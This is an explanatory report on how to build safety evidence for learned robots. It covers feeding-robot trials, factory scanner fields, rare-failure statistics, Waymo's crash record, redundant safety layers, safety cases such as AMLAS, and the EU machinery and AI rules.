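Feeding robots are a useful comparison because moving a fork towards someone's face is obviously hazardous. Most research on them has taken place in laboratories, according to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), although a few teams have recently worked outside them. An earlier project, *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), approached real use in stages. Nine able-bodied people tried the robot first, and the lead researcher tested it on himself over a longer period. A man with a disability then used it at home for three days, and finally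 eight people with motor impairments used it in the laboratory.

Nanavati and colleagues built a robot arm that holds a fork and mounts on a wheelchair or a table. The user chooses a bite by tapping on a camera image. One learned model outlines the piece of food, another selects how to pick it up, and a face detector guides the fork to the mouth. A conventional safety layer stops the arm if it meets more than 1 newton of force while approaching the face, if the user presses an emergency button, or if the software that checks the sensors sends no signal for half a second.

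In the first study, six people who need help with eating each used the robot to eat a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The robot picked up a bite in 65% to 88% of attempts, depending on the user. It brought the fork within eating reach in every attempt for five users and in 94% of attempts for the sixth. Problems occurred at every meal. Users resolved 47 of them themselves, including 22 at one meal where pop-up windows kept covering the controls. The researchers stepped in 24 times to move a plate, straighten the fork or restart the software.

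One of the six, Jonathan Ko, who has quadriplegia and is a co-author of the paper, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Every approach to Ko's mouth had worked in the cafeteria, but at home the robot managed at least 80% of the approaches by itself at only six of the ten meals. Lamps, windows and white surfaces interfered with face detection, and at one meal the software detected reflections on Ko's forehead as a face until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting, Ko didn't want the robot to approach by itself because the fork might come near his eyes. A joystick close to his face and a laptop in front of him also left the arm little room.

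Because the user was the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the place better than most do. However, the researchers had also updated the software, and the camera mount was damaged on the way to Ko's home, which pushed the fork slightly off target. A robot that people take from place to place will sometimes be damaged on the way, so a test that includes such damage is closer to real use.

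Ko worked around these problems in ways the researchers had not foreseen. He changed the arm's resting position so that turning one joint brought the fork straight to his mouth. This let him bypass the face detector by pressing one button. A laboratory test of the face detector would have recorded its failures but not this solution.

The study is much better evidence about the robot's usefulness than about its injury rate. The robot fed people for just over 15 hours in total, the surroundings in the first study were fairly controlled, and Ko had helped to design the system. Researchers were present at every meal to prepare the food, set up the robot and watch the software, and Ko said he would have eaten differently without them there. The next step would be a longer trial with other users and no researchers in the room, as Nanavati and colleagues recommend.

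### Watching people in two factories

The Fraunhofer team studied robots that were already in production. In both factory cells, a laser scanner stops the robot when someone enters a protective field around it. Engineers usually size this field for the worst case, without knowing where people really walk. The minimum distance, *R*, has to satisfy

*R* ≥ *vt* + *h*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *v*²/2*a* + *C*

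Here *v* is the robot's speed, *h* is the speed of a walking person (1.6 metres per second), *t* is the reaction time of the scanner and controls, *a* is how hard the robot can brake, and *C* is an allowance for measurement error and for how far someone can reach in before the scanner detects them. The first term is the distance the robot travels before it starts braking, the second is the distance the person walks before the robot stops, and the third is the robot's braking distance.

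As an invented example, suppose the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the allowance is 0.2 metres. The robot then needs a field of 1.77 metres at 1 metre per second and 1.41 metres at 0.75 metres per second. If the larger field reaches into a walkway, every passer-by would stop the faster robot, so the slower one may get more done.

To find the best compromise, Bajrami and colleagues recorded people's positions with a depth camera over several shifts. They replayed the recorded paths against each possible field, counted the stops it would have caused, and compared the time lost to those stops with the time lost by moving more slowly. In the cell they describe in detail, they proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, just over 17%. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

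The camera uses a learned model to find people, but it has no part in stopping the robot. A mistake by the model would lead to worse advice, but a safety engineer reviews that advice before changing anything, and the laser scanner would still protect people. The companies agreed to take part only on this condition. This arrangement gives researchers access to working factories, where they can collect evidence about real use without making anyone's safety depend on an experimental system.

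This evidence covers where people go and how much work gets done, but not injuries or near misses. Replaying old paths also assumes that a smaller field won't change how people walk, and only new recordings made after the change could confirm that. With only two cells, the 9% is only an indication of what other factories could expect. Passing traffic differed noticeably between the two cells, and the researchers concluded that a field that suits one cell probably can't simply be copied to another.

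Researchers also can't tell from position data why someone enters the field. They have to watch the work and ask the people who do it. At the packing station, a camera would show packers reaching past the arm dozens of times a shift, and a packer might explain that the tape is on the wrong side of the bench. Moving the tape could prevent more dangerous reaches than retraining the detector.

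## How much testing a safety claim needs

Testing the packing arm in the warehouse, with the packers who will use it, removes most doubts about whether the results apply there, but it doesn't show how rare accidents are. If 500 handovers pass without a fast contact, the true rate could be zero or several a shift, so the firm has to calculate which rates this result rules out.

### The rule of three

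Let *p* be the chance that a handover ends in a fast contact. If *n* handovers are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%, so the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run is the one that satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

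*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three states that if a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 30 trials without a failure, the limit is 3/30, or 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). A robot with a 10% chance of failing each trial would still complete 30 trials without a failure about 4% of the time.

For the firm's 500 laboratory handovers, the limit is 0.6%, or 12 fast contacts in a shift of 2,000 handovers. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm needs 30,000 clean handovers, or 15 shifts. If one fast contact occurs during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n* and the firm needs roughly 47,000 handovers in total. The firm also can't repair the fault and continue the count, because the repair may have changed the arm's behaviour in other ways.

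A test this strict will fail many arms that meet the firm's claim. If an arm's true rate is one fast contact in 30,000 handovers, a third of the rate the firm wants to claim, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 handovers without a fast contact. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the claimed rate.

### What the standards expect of a safety function

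Designers of machine controls work with much lower failure rates. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of those controls, defines five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). *Performance Level (PL)*, a manual from the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric, explains that each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone.

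The rule of three also works for hours of operation, if failures occur at a constant average rate. The table gives the failure-free time needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function's failure rate is below the upper limit for each level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one robot running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 |
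| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 342 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 3,420 |

Level d is usual for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2 now lists a default level for almost every safety function. The default is d for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a safeguard such as a laser scanner is triggered, and for the function that limits a robot to a reduced speed of at most 0.25 metres per second. The emergency stop button defaults to c. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only b. A designer can depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

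A thousand robots could accumulate three million hours in 125 days. But they would all have to run the same software and do the same kind of job, and people would have to work beside them before anyone knew whether they were safe.

Engineers avoid the wait by calculating the failure rate instead of observing it. According to IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, the estimate depends on how long each component typically lasts before a dangerous failure, whether a second channel can take over from the first, how many faults the system's self-tests detect, and how well the channels resist failing together. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives a method for the calculation using Markov models, which track the probability that a system is in each of several states, such as working or failed.

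This method suits relays and valves, which wear out or break at random. A detector that overlooks a black glove on a black tray will overlook it again tomorrow, even though nothing has broken. Engineers call this a systematic failure because it comes from the design or the specification. The standard requires measures against systematic failures but, according to IFA, assesses those measures qualitatively, without calculating a rate. Its section on software also has no specific requirements for AI, according to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV). A camera and computer whose hardware meets level d could therefore run a detector that misses one hand in ten.

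The packing station handles 2,000 handovers in an eight-hour shift, or 250 an hour, so three million hours would contain 750 million handovers. The detector missed ten hands in 10,000 test images. If it missed the same share of real reaches, it would miss one every four hours. This rate is only loosely comparable with level d's one in a million hours, because the next image may catch a hand that the last one missed, and most misses won't end in a fast contact. But together those two factors would have to reduce the rate by a factor of 250,000 to reach one in a million hours.

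The problem is older than learned robots. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that it would take an exorbitant amount of statistical testing to demonstrate the reliability of life-critical software. They found that reliability growth models, which forecast future failures from the trend in past ones as programmers fix bugs, didn't remove the need for this testing. Simulating 750 million handovers is possible, but as SureSim showed, extra simulations can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few real trials to check them against.

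Testing can still support more modest claims. A rig that pushes a dummy hand towards the arm every ten seconds would complete 30,000 reaches, enough to support a limit of one in 10,000, in about three and a half days. At the same pace, 750 million reaches would take almost 240 years.

### Thirty thousand trials in one room

These limits all assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials in one room usually aren't. They share the same lamps, bench and camera position, and often the same people, so any conditions that happen to suit the robot will be present in every trial.

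Suppose one warehouse in ten has lamps whose glare hides hands from the detector, and fast contacts happen only there. A laboratory without such lamps could run 30,000 clean handovers, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of one fast contact in 10,000 handovers. That limit would be correct for the laboratory, but the tests would not measure the effect of glare. To show that fewer than one warehouse in ten has the problem, the firm would need clean results from 29 randomly chosen warehouses, with enough handovers in each for the glare to have an effect.

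The same reasoning applies to people. Ten engineers took the 500 parts in the laboratory. If fast contacts depend mainly on how a person reaches, the firm has tested only ten reaching styles. Even if the ten had been a random sample of packers, a test with no fast contacts would still be consistent with up to 26% of packers reaching in a way that causes them.

Most cases lie between these extremes, and survey statisticians have an approximate formula for them. If each person does *m* trials, and the results of two trials by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials are worth about

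*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 handovers each and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 handovers are worth about 85, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to 3.5%. Unfortunately, a clean run can't be used to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to show whether they cluster in a few people. The firm has to assume a value or learn it from something more common than a fast contact, such as how close each person's hand comes to the moving arm.

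### A clean record made of easy cases

The trials also have to reflect how often each situation occurs in use, because a test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the situations it contains.

Suppose that 95% of handovers in the warehouse begin with an ordinary reach and 5% with an early grab, and that the firm's 30,000 clean trials are all ordinary reaches. The limit for those is 0.01%. For early grabs there is no evidence, so the rate could in principle be 100%, and the overall rate could be as high as 5%. If the firm then stages 3,000 early grabs with a dummy hand and all are clean, the limit for early grabs falls to 0.1%. The overall limit becomes 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 0.1%, or 0.0145%, which is about one in 7,000. (The confidence is a little below 95%, since both limits have to hold at once.)

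The extra 3,000 trials lowered the limit far more than another 30,000 ordinary reaches would have. But the result assumes that early grabs make up 5% of handovers. If they rise to 20% in the weeks before Christmas, the limit doubles to about 0.028%, or one in 3,600, without any change in the arm.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars have more operating experience among the public than any other safety-critical learned robot. Waymo, the American company that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

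| | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| **All** | **271.3** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **82%** |

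The human figure of 3.77 is an average weighted by the miles that Waymo's cars drove in each city. If all the driving had been in Los Angeles, the same cars would have shown a 65% reduction instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human rate within each city, because crashes are more common in dense areas and its cars drive there more than the average motorist does. It can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

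Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at human drivers' rate. They had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The company did this analysis itself, but an outside analysis agrees with its main finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covers an earlier period with about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers removed incidents that a person would not normally have reported to the police. They found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than the rate for human drivers, though the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes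 its driverless mileage.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured people less often than human drivers would have on the same streets. Deaths are rarer, and the evidence about them is still thin. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about them. By the rule of three, even if there had been no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, that would only put the fatal crash rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. American roads as a whole have a little over one death per 100 million miles.

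The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that it is hard to draw definitive conclusions from miles driven by cars that have since changed (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them up would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair. To show from its own record that it causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one. A fleet that covers millions of miles a week can do that in weeks, but a packing firm with one robot arm can't run a comparable test.

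### Three cars in a construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

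Sataua explains that Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Similar incidents in May led to an earlier restriction, corrective measures and a nationwide pause. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July, but the cars continued to enter construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The crash record covers 271 million miles, all on surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles to compare. The freeway suspension therefore doesn't contradict it. Even a very large amount of testing can leave out a whole class of situations.

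Even if the record had included freeways, an average could have hidden the problem. Suppose a car meets a construction closure once in a million miles and wrongly enters it half the time. If one in 100 of those entries injured someone, closures would add 0.005 injury crashes per million miles, less than 1% of the cars' current rate. That average would greatly understate the risk to a road worker inside the closure, who relies on cars staying out. The crash rate would also leave out every entry that ended harmlessly.

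The fact that three cars went into the same closure is also significant. Human drivers make different mistakes, so we can infer little from one driver's error about the next driver. Cars in one fleet largely share their software, so whatever misleads one may mislead the others. Adding cars to a fleet therefore increases the mileage faster than the number of independent tests.

### Can a conventional safety layer carry the burden?

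Many engineers would argue that nobody has to prove that a learned policy fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours. They can show by calculation that a conventional safety layer meets that figure, and the learned policy then affects only how well the robot works.

This is true of many industrial robots. If a certified controller holds the packing arm to 0.25 metres per second at all times, even a detector that misses every hand cannot cause a fast contact. The laser scanners in the two German factory cells likewise protected people whatever mistakes the researchers' learned model made.

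The argument weakens when the firm also wants speed and relies on the detector and a second layer to back each other up. If the detector misses one hand in 1,000, the second layer misses one in 10,000, and the two fail independently, both will miss the same hand once in ten million reaches (1,000 × 10,000). The firm could support its half of that claim, the detector's miss rate, with only 3,000 clean trials.

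The result changes if the second layer is a simple program that stops the arm when anything moves in the image from the same camera. The program still misses one hand in 10,000, but half of those misses happen because something is blocking the camera, which makes the detector miss the hand too. Both layers then fail together about once in 20,000 reaches, 500 times as often as multiplying their miss rates would give.

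Using separate sensors helps, but it doesn't guarantee that their misses are independent. Perhaps 1% of reaches come from behind the stack of cartons, where the detector misses 5% of hands and a laser scanner misses 0.5%. Elsewhere both do better, so their overall miss rates are the same as before. Even if their misses behind the cartons are independent of each other, both will miss the same hand about once in 400,000 reaches, because both miss most often in the same place.

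| Relation between the two layers | Both miss | Shifts between joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 in 10,000,000 reaches | 5,000 |
| Separate sensors, both weaker behind the cartons | 1 in 400,000 | 200 |
| Same camera | 1 in 20,000 | 10 |

The two layers have the same individual miss rates in all three cases, so testing each layer alone would not distinguish the cases. Confirming the first row directly would take 30 million clean reaches. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about separately written versions of a program. They argue that experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently at very low failure rates, and that the theoretical arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

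Machine designers already know this problem from hardware. In an example from IFA, two standard controllers monitor the same function, and one surge in the power supply can disable both, even if their designs differ. The standard therefore requires specific measures against common-cause failures in two-channel systems. For a robot, the useful measures are giving the second layer its own sensor, mounting it where the same obstacle can't block both sensors, and staging tests of the cases that are hard for each.

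A learned policy can also weaken a conventional safety layer by triggering it too often. Some safety systems have a single working channel and check it for faults at intervals. According to DGUV, such a system must either test itself at least 100 times as often as it has to act, or test itself when it is needed, quickly enough to prevent the hazard. Under the first option, an arm that triggers a protective stop once an hour needs a self-test at least every 36 seconds. If a new policy moves closer to people and triggers a stop every minute, it needs one every 0.6 seconds. An approval of the layer for the old policy therefore may not cover the new one.

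### Contact, learned perception and robots that can fall over

Some tasks leave little for a safety layer to block. A robot that washes someone's back has to touch them, so a layer that blocked all contact would prevent the task. The layer can limit force instead, but a force that is harmless on the back may be painful on a wound. A limit high enough to let the robot lift a patient's arm may also let it twist a stiff shoulder. Below the limit, the patient's safety depends on where and how the policy makes the robot press.

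In other robots, the protective layer itself relies on learned perception. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged warehouse robot that can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot uses cameras and the company's own AI algorithms to detect people, then moves aside, stops or drops to its knees, depending on the kind of human presence.

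Getting out of the way and becoming stable are sensible responses, but both depend on first detecting the person, so this layer can't be treated as a proven backup for an unproven part. It needs the same evidence as the packing arm's detector, including its miss rate for people who are crouching, half hidden or in wheelchairs, and a test of whether it fails in the same situations as the robot's other sensors.

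Kneeling also addresses a problem that a bench-mounted arm doesn't have. Cutting the power and applying the brakes normally stops such an arm safely. A two-legged robot needs active control to stay upright, so cutting the power can drop it onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) notes that this complicates emergency switch-off, and that international safety standards for humanoid robots are still in development, although a market research firm projects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026.

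A walking robot therefore has to keep working for some time after it detects danger. If it took two seconds to kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres, so the robot would have to detect people from further away than a robot arm does. If a learned policy controls its balance, that policy also has to work during the emergency, perhaps on a wet floor or while the robot is holding a heavy box. A separate certified computer could command the robot to kneel, but it couldn't ensure that the robot knelt without falling.

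Generative Bionics, an Italian company, is combining independent safety-critical controls with a skin that senses touch, pressure and nearby objects. The skin doesn't need a camera's view, so it could detect someone hidden behind a stack of cartons, though only at close range. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard for early 2027.

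## What safety cases, standards and the law require

The packing firm has test scores, simulations, laboratory trials and calculations about rare failures. Each supports only part of the claim that the arm will be safe in the warehouse. A safety case explains in writing how this evidence is meant to support the whole claim, so that someone outside the firm can check the reasoning as well as the numbers.

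### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer starts with a claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The writer also states the context and assumptions, because the argument holds only under those conditions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

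Suppose the firm claims that its detector finds gloved hands often enough, and cites a test in which it missed 200 of 5,000 images of gloved hands. The firm has to explain in its argument why those images represent the gloves used in the warehouse and why a 4% miss rate is acceptable. Once the firm writes this down, a reader may notice that most of the images show white gloves and that the warehouse issues black ones.

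A safety case can still mislead, because the firm that writes it usually wants approval and so has a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop once it has enough. Independent reviewers and testers reduce this risk if they have the time and access to question the assumptions.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety case for a learned component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a stop-sign detector for a driverless car.

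In the first stage, engineers work out what the component has to do for the whole system to be safe. They ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, how many camera frames show each sign, and how far away the car must detect it to brake in time. In the example, the detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The chance of reporting a sign that isn't there has to stay below 1% per frame, because a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision.

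In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into measures of a model's performance. In the example, the model must reach a mean average precision of 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. This score combines misses, false alarms and position errors, which is risky for safety because fewer false alarms can make up for more misses. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold is rarely enough, and they require engineers to show that a model that meets it also meets the original requirements.

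The third stage makes four demands on the data:

- **Relevant** data match the place of use and the equipment. The example's images come from Germany, so the engineers have to remove signs that don't occur on British roads.
- **Complete** data contain all the conditions listed in the second stage. The example has too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones.
- **Accurate** data have correct measurements and labels. The engineers train the labellers and check a random sample of their work.
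- **Balanced** data have enough examples of every class. The engineers merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs.

Completeness is close to coverage, while balance often conflicts with matching the frequencies of real use.

In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and pick the best compromise between misses and false alarms. In the fifth, independent testers try the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. These data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so the test score doesn't measure how often the model would fail in use. The testers can sometimes also prove mathematically that small disturbances to the input won't change the model's output, but such proofs don't yet scale to many of the networks that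 industry uses.

In the sixth stage, engineers put the model into the real system. The car's computer in the example needs a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate, so they repeat the tests on that computer. They also plan how to monitor the model once it is in use.

Other researchers have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, which is some independent evidence that engineers can follow it, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to set precise safety metrics and how to justify the four data demands on safety grounds.

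### A safety case for the hand detector

The numbers in this example are invented. The firm's main claim is that packers at this bench will suffer a fast contact in fewer than one in 10,000 handovers. Suppose that in staged trials, one missed hand in 20 ends in a fast contact, because most hands don't cross the arm's path. To meet the claim, the detector must then miss fewer than one hand in 500, or 0.2%.

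The engineers also have to define a miss. If the camera takes 30 images a second, the hand and arm get 9 centimetres closer for each image in which the detector overlooks the hand. The 0.9-metre slowing zone has only 3 centimetres to spare, so the engineers enlarge it to 1 metre, which allows for one overlooked image but not two. A miss now means that the detector overlooks the hand in both of the first two images. The engineers have to measure how often this happens directly instead of squaring the rate for a single image, because misses in successive images aren't independent.

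The firm applies the 0.2% limit separately to bare hands, each type of glove, splints and prosthetic hands, so that the claim survives a change in their proportions. The case then needs evidence for several smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The data show the hands that appear at this bench | Images from a year of work, and glove purchase records | A type of hand or glove that nobody listed |
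| The labels are correct | Two labellers, plus staged reaches at known times | Both labellers overlook the same black gloves |
| The detector misses fewer than 0.2% of each type | 1,500 varied reaches per type without a miss | Reaches that come from only a few people |
| It works as well on the installed equipment | The same tests repeated at the bench | A delay in the camera's cable |
| At most one miss in 20 ends in a fast contact | Trials with a dummy hand | Packers who reach faster than the dummy |
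| Someone will act on relevant changes | A procedure for approving gloves, software and layout | A supervisor who buys gloves without telling the engineers |

A detector that misses 4% of gloved hands would fail this case by a wide margin, since it would allow one fast contact in every 500 gloved handovers. The firm would have to retrain the detector, issue gloves that are easier to detect, or run the arm slowly whenever packers wear gloves.

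Even a successful safety case would cover only the detector, so Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with methods that assess the wider system. An assessment of the whole workstation would have to cover hazards such as a packer who comes up head first beside the arm, with no hand in view.

### Policies that learn by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that engineers collect the data before they train the model, but in reinforcement learning the robot produces its own data as it trains. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a version called AMLAS-RL, using a delivery vehicle as the example. According to the paper, the third and fourth stages overlap because the reward influences which situations the robot explores. If the packing arm loses reward whenever it comes near a hand, for example, it may learn to stay away and get little practice at moving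 safely around one.

The paper includes no demonstration on a physical robot and no way to produce safety evidence when training happens in simulation. It leaves both to future work, although they matter greatly for robots that operate beside people.

A firm that buys a large pretrained robot model often can't inspect its training data, so it can't show that those data are relevant or accurate. Its safety case would have to depend much more on its own tests of the finished behaviour. Paterson and colleagues limit their method mainly to traditional models and don't address generative AI such as large language models.

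### What ISO 10218 asks of makers and integrators

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 divides responsibility between the company that makes a robot and the company that builds it into a workstation. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, treats the robot as an incomplete machine. It covers the maker's design of stopping functions and speed limits, the measurement of stopping times and distances, cybersecurity and the instruction handbook. It also sorts robots into two classes for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on controls working correctly) and adds a force test for Class I robots.

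Part 2 applies to the integrator, who has to protect operators during installation, programming, operation, maintenance and repair. It now contains most of the former technical specification on collaborative robots. At the packing station, the arm's maker would supply its stopping distances, and the integrator would have to show that the arm, camera, bench and cartons are safe together.

Part 1 has no section on learned functions, and its contents list, summary of the main changes and list of required standards don't mention AI or machine learning. A learned detector therefore comes under the general requirements for safety functions, which refer to ISO 13849-1. That standard has no specific requirements for AI software either, so neither document gives an integrator guidance on how many examples of a given condition, such as black gloves, to test.

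Part 1 also excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and robots that lift people, so robots that feed people or wash patients need other standards.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address AI more directly in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024. It classifies AI by its role, such as making decisions within a safety function or helping engineers design one. It also classifies the technology by whether existing safety methods can handle it, additional measures are needed, or no adequate measures are known. A neural network that decides when a robot arm slows down has one of the most demanding roles. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, but the two organisations have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to go further.

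### The Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive (EU-OSHA, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*). Manufacturers may sell a machine in the EU only if it meets the health and safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III. They can assess most machines themselves, but six categories need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the job.

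Two of the six categories concern machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other is machines with such a system built in, unless the system has already been put on the market separately. For these machines, the outside assessment covers only the learned system, not the whole machine.

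The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or any system whose behaviour came from training. The difference matters because most learned models stop changing before they are installed. The packing firm's detector, for example, keeps the same numerical settings until engineers replace it.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, supports the broad reading, arguing that learned behaviour can be complex and unpredictable no matter when the learning took place. Nemko, another testing company, also writes that any machine with an AI safety function needs assessment by a notified body. Both companies sell compliance services, so they stand to gain if more products need assessment.

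The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, because a frozen detector doesn't evolve by itself and changes only when engineers retrain it. The rule's purpose is a good reason for the broad reading. A frozen detector that can't see black gloves is just as dangerous as one that is still learning, and the narrow reading would leave the category almost empty. A manufacturer can't safely assume that either reading will prevail.

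The dispute may make little difference for some products. Part B of Annex I, the regulation's second list, includes protective devices that detect people. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance) covering all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no such standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. A supplier that sells a frozen hand detector as a separate protective device may therefore need a notified body anyway. The dispute matters more for a detector that a manufacturer builds into its own machine.

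Official guidance may settle the question. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission planned to publish its guide to the regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had released some draft chapters. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery also lists a recommendation sheet on the two machine-learning categories, number 00.513, in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

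Annex III of the European Union's regulation already contains some requirements for self-evolving systems. Such a system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It must allow people to correct the machine at all times and record data about its safety decisions, which the manufacturer must keep available for a year. The regulation doesn't specify how many trials a detector needs. Where there are no harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the state of science and technology, partly to avoid liability. This gives manufacturers some practical reason to use methods such as AMLAS, although the regulation doesn't require them.

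### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act was originally going to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. The Commission must write the other relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

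They have to reflect the Act's duties on data, testing, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 10, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They also have to suit the people with whom the system will be used and take account of the system's geographical, behavioural and functional setting. For the packing firm, that would include gloved packers reaching around a stack of cartons.

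The 2026 amendments did not change these requirements, which are close to three of the four in AMLAS. But standards will have to define "sufficiently representative" precisely.

The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. Testing in real conditions is optional, so a provider could meet this requirement with laboratory results alone, if those were adequate for the system's intended purpose.

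Under the Act's new Article 60a, each member state may decide whether manufacturers of products like machinery can use the Act's route for real-world tests before sale. A state that allows these tests has to adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the manufacturer has to agree a test plan with the national authority. Most of the Act's usual conditions apply, including informed consent and a six-month limit, which the manufacturer can extend by another six months. Consent is difficult at work because a temporary packer, for example, may not feel free to refuse.

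The amendments also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The packing firm's detector would still count, even if the firm described it as a way to run the arm faster, because the arm can hit a hand at speed if the detector misses it.

The dispute over frozen models affects these duties too. The Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product must undergo third-party assessment, and the requirements that the Commission is writing cover only high-risk systems. On the narrow reading, a frozen detector built into a packing machine could therefore be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the new data duties.

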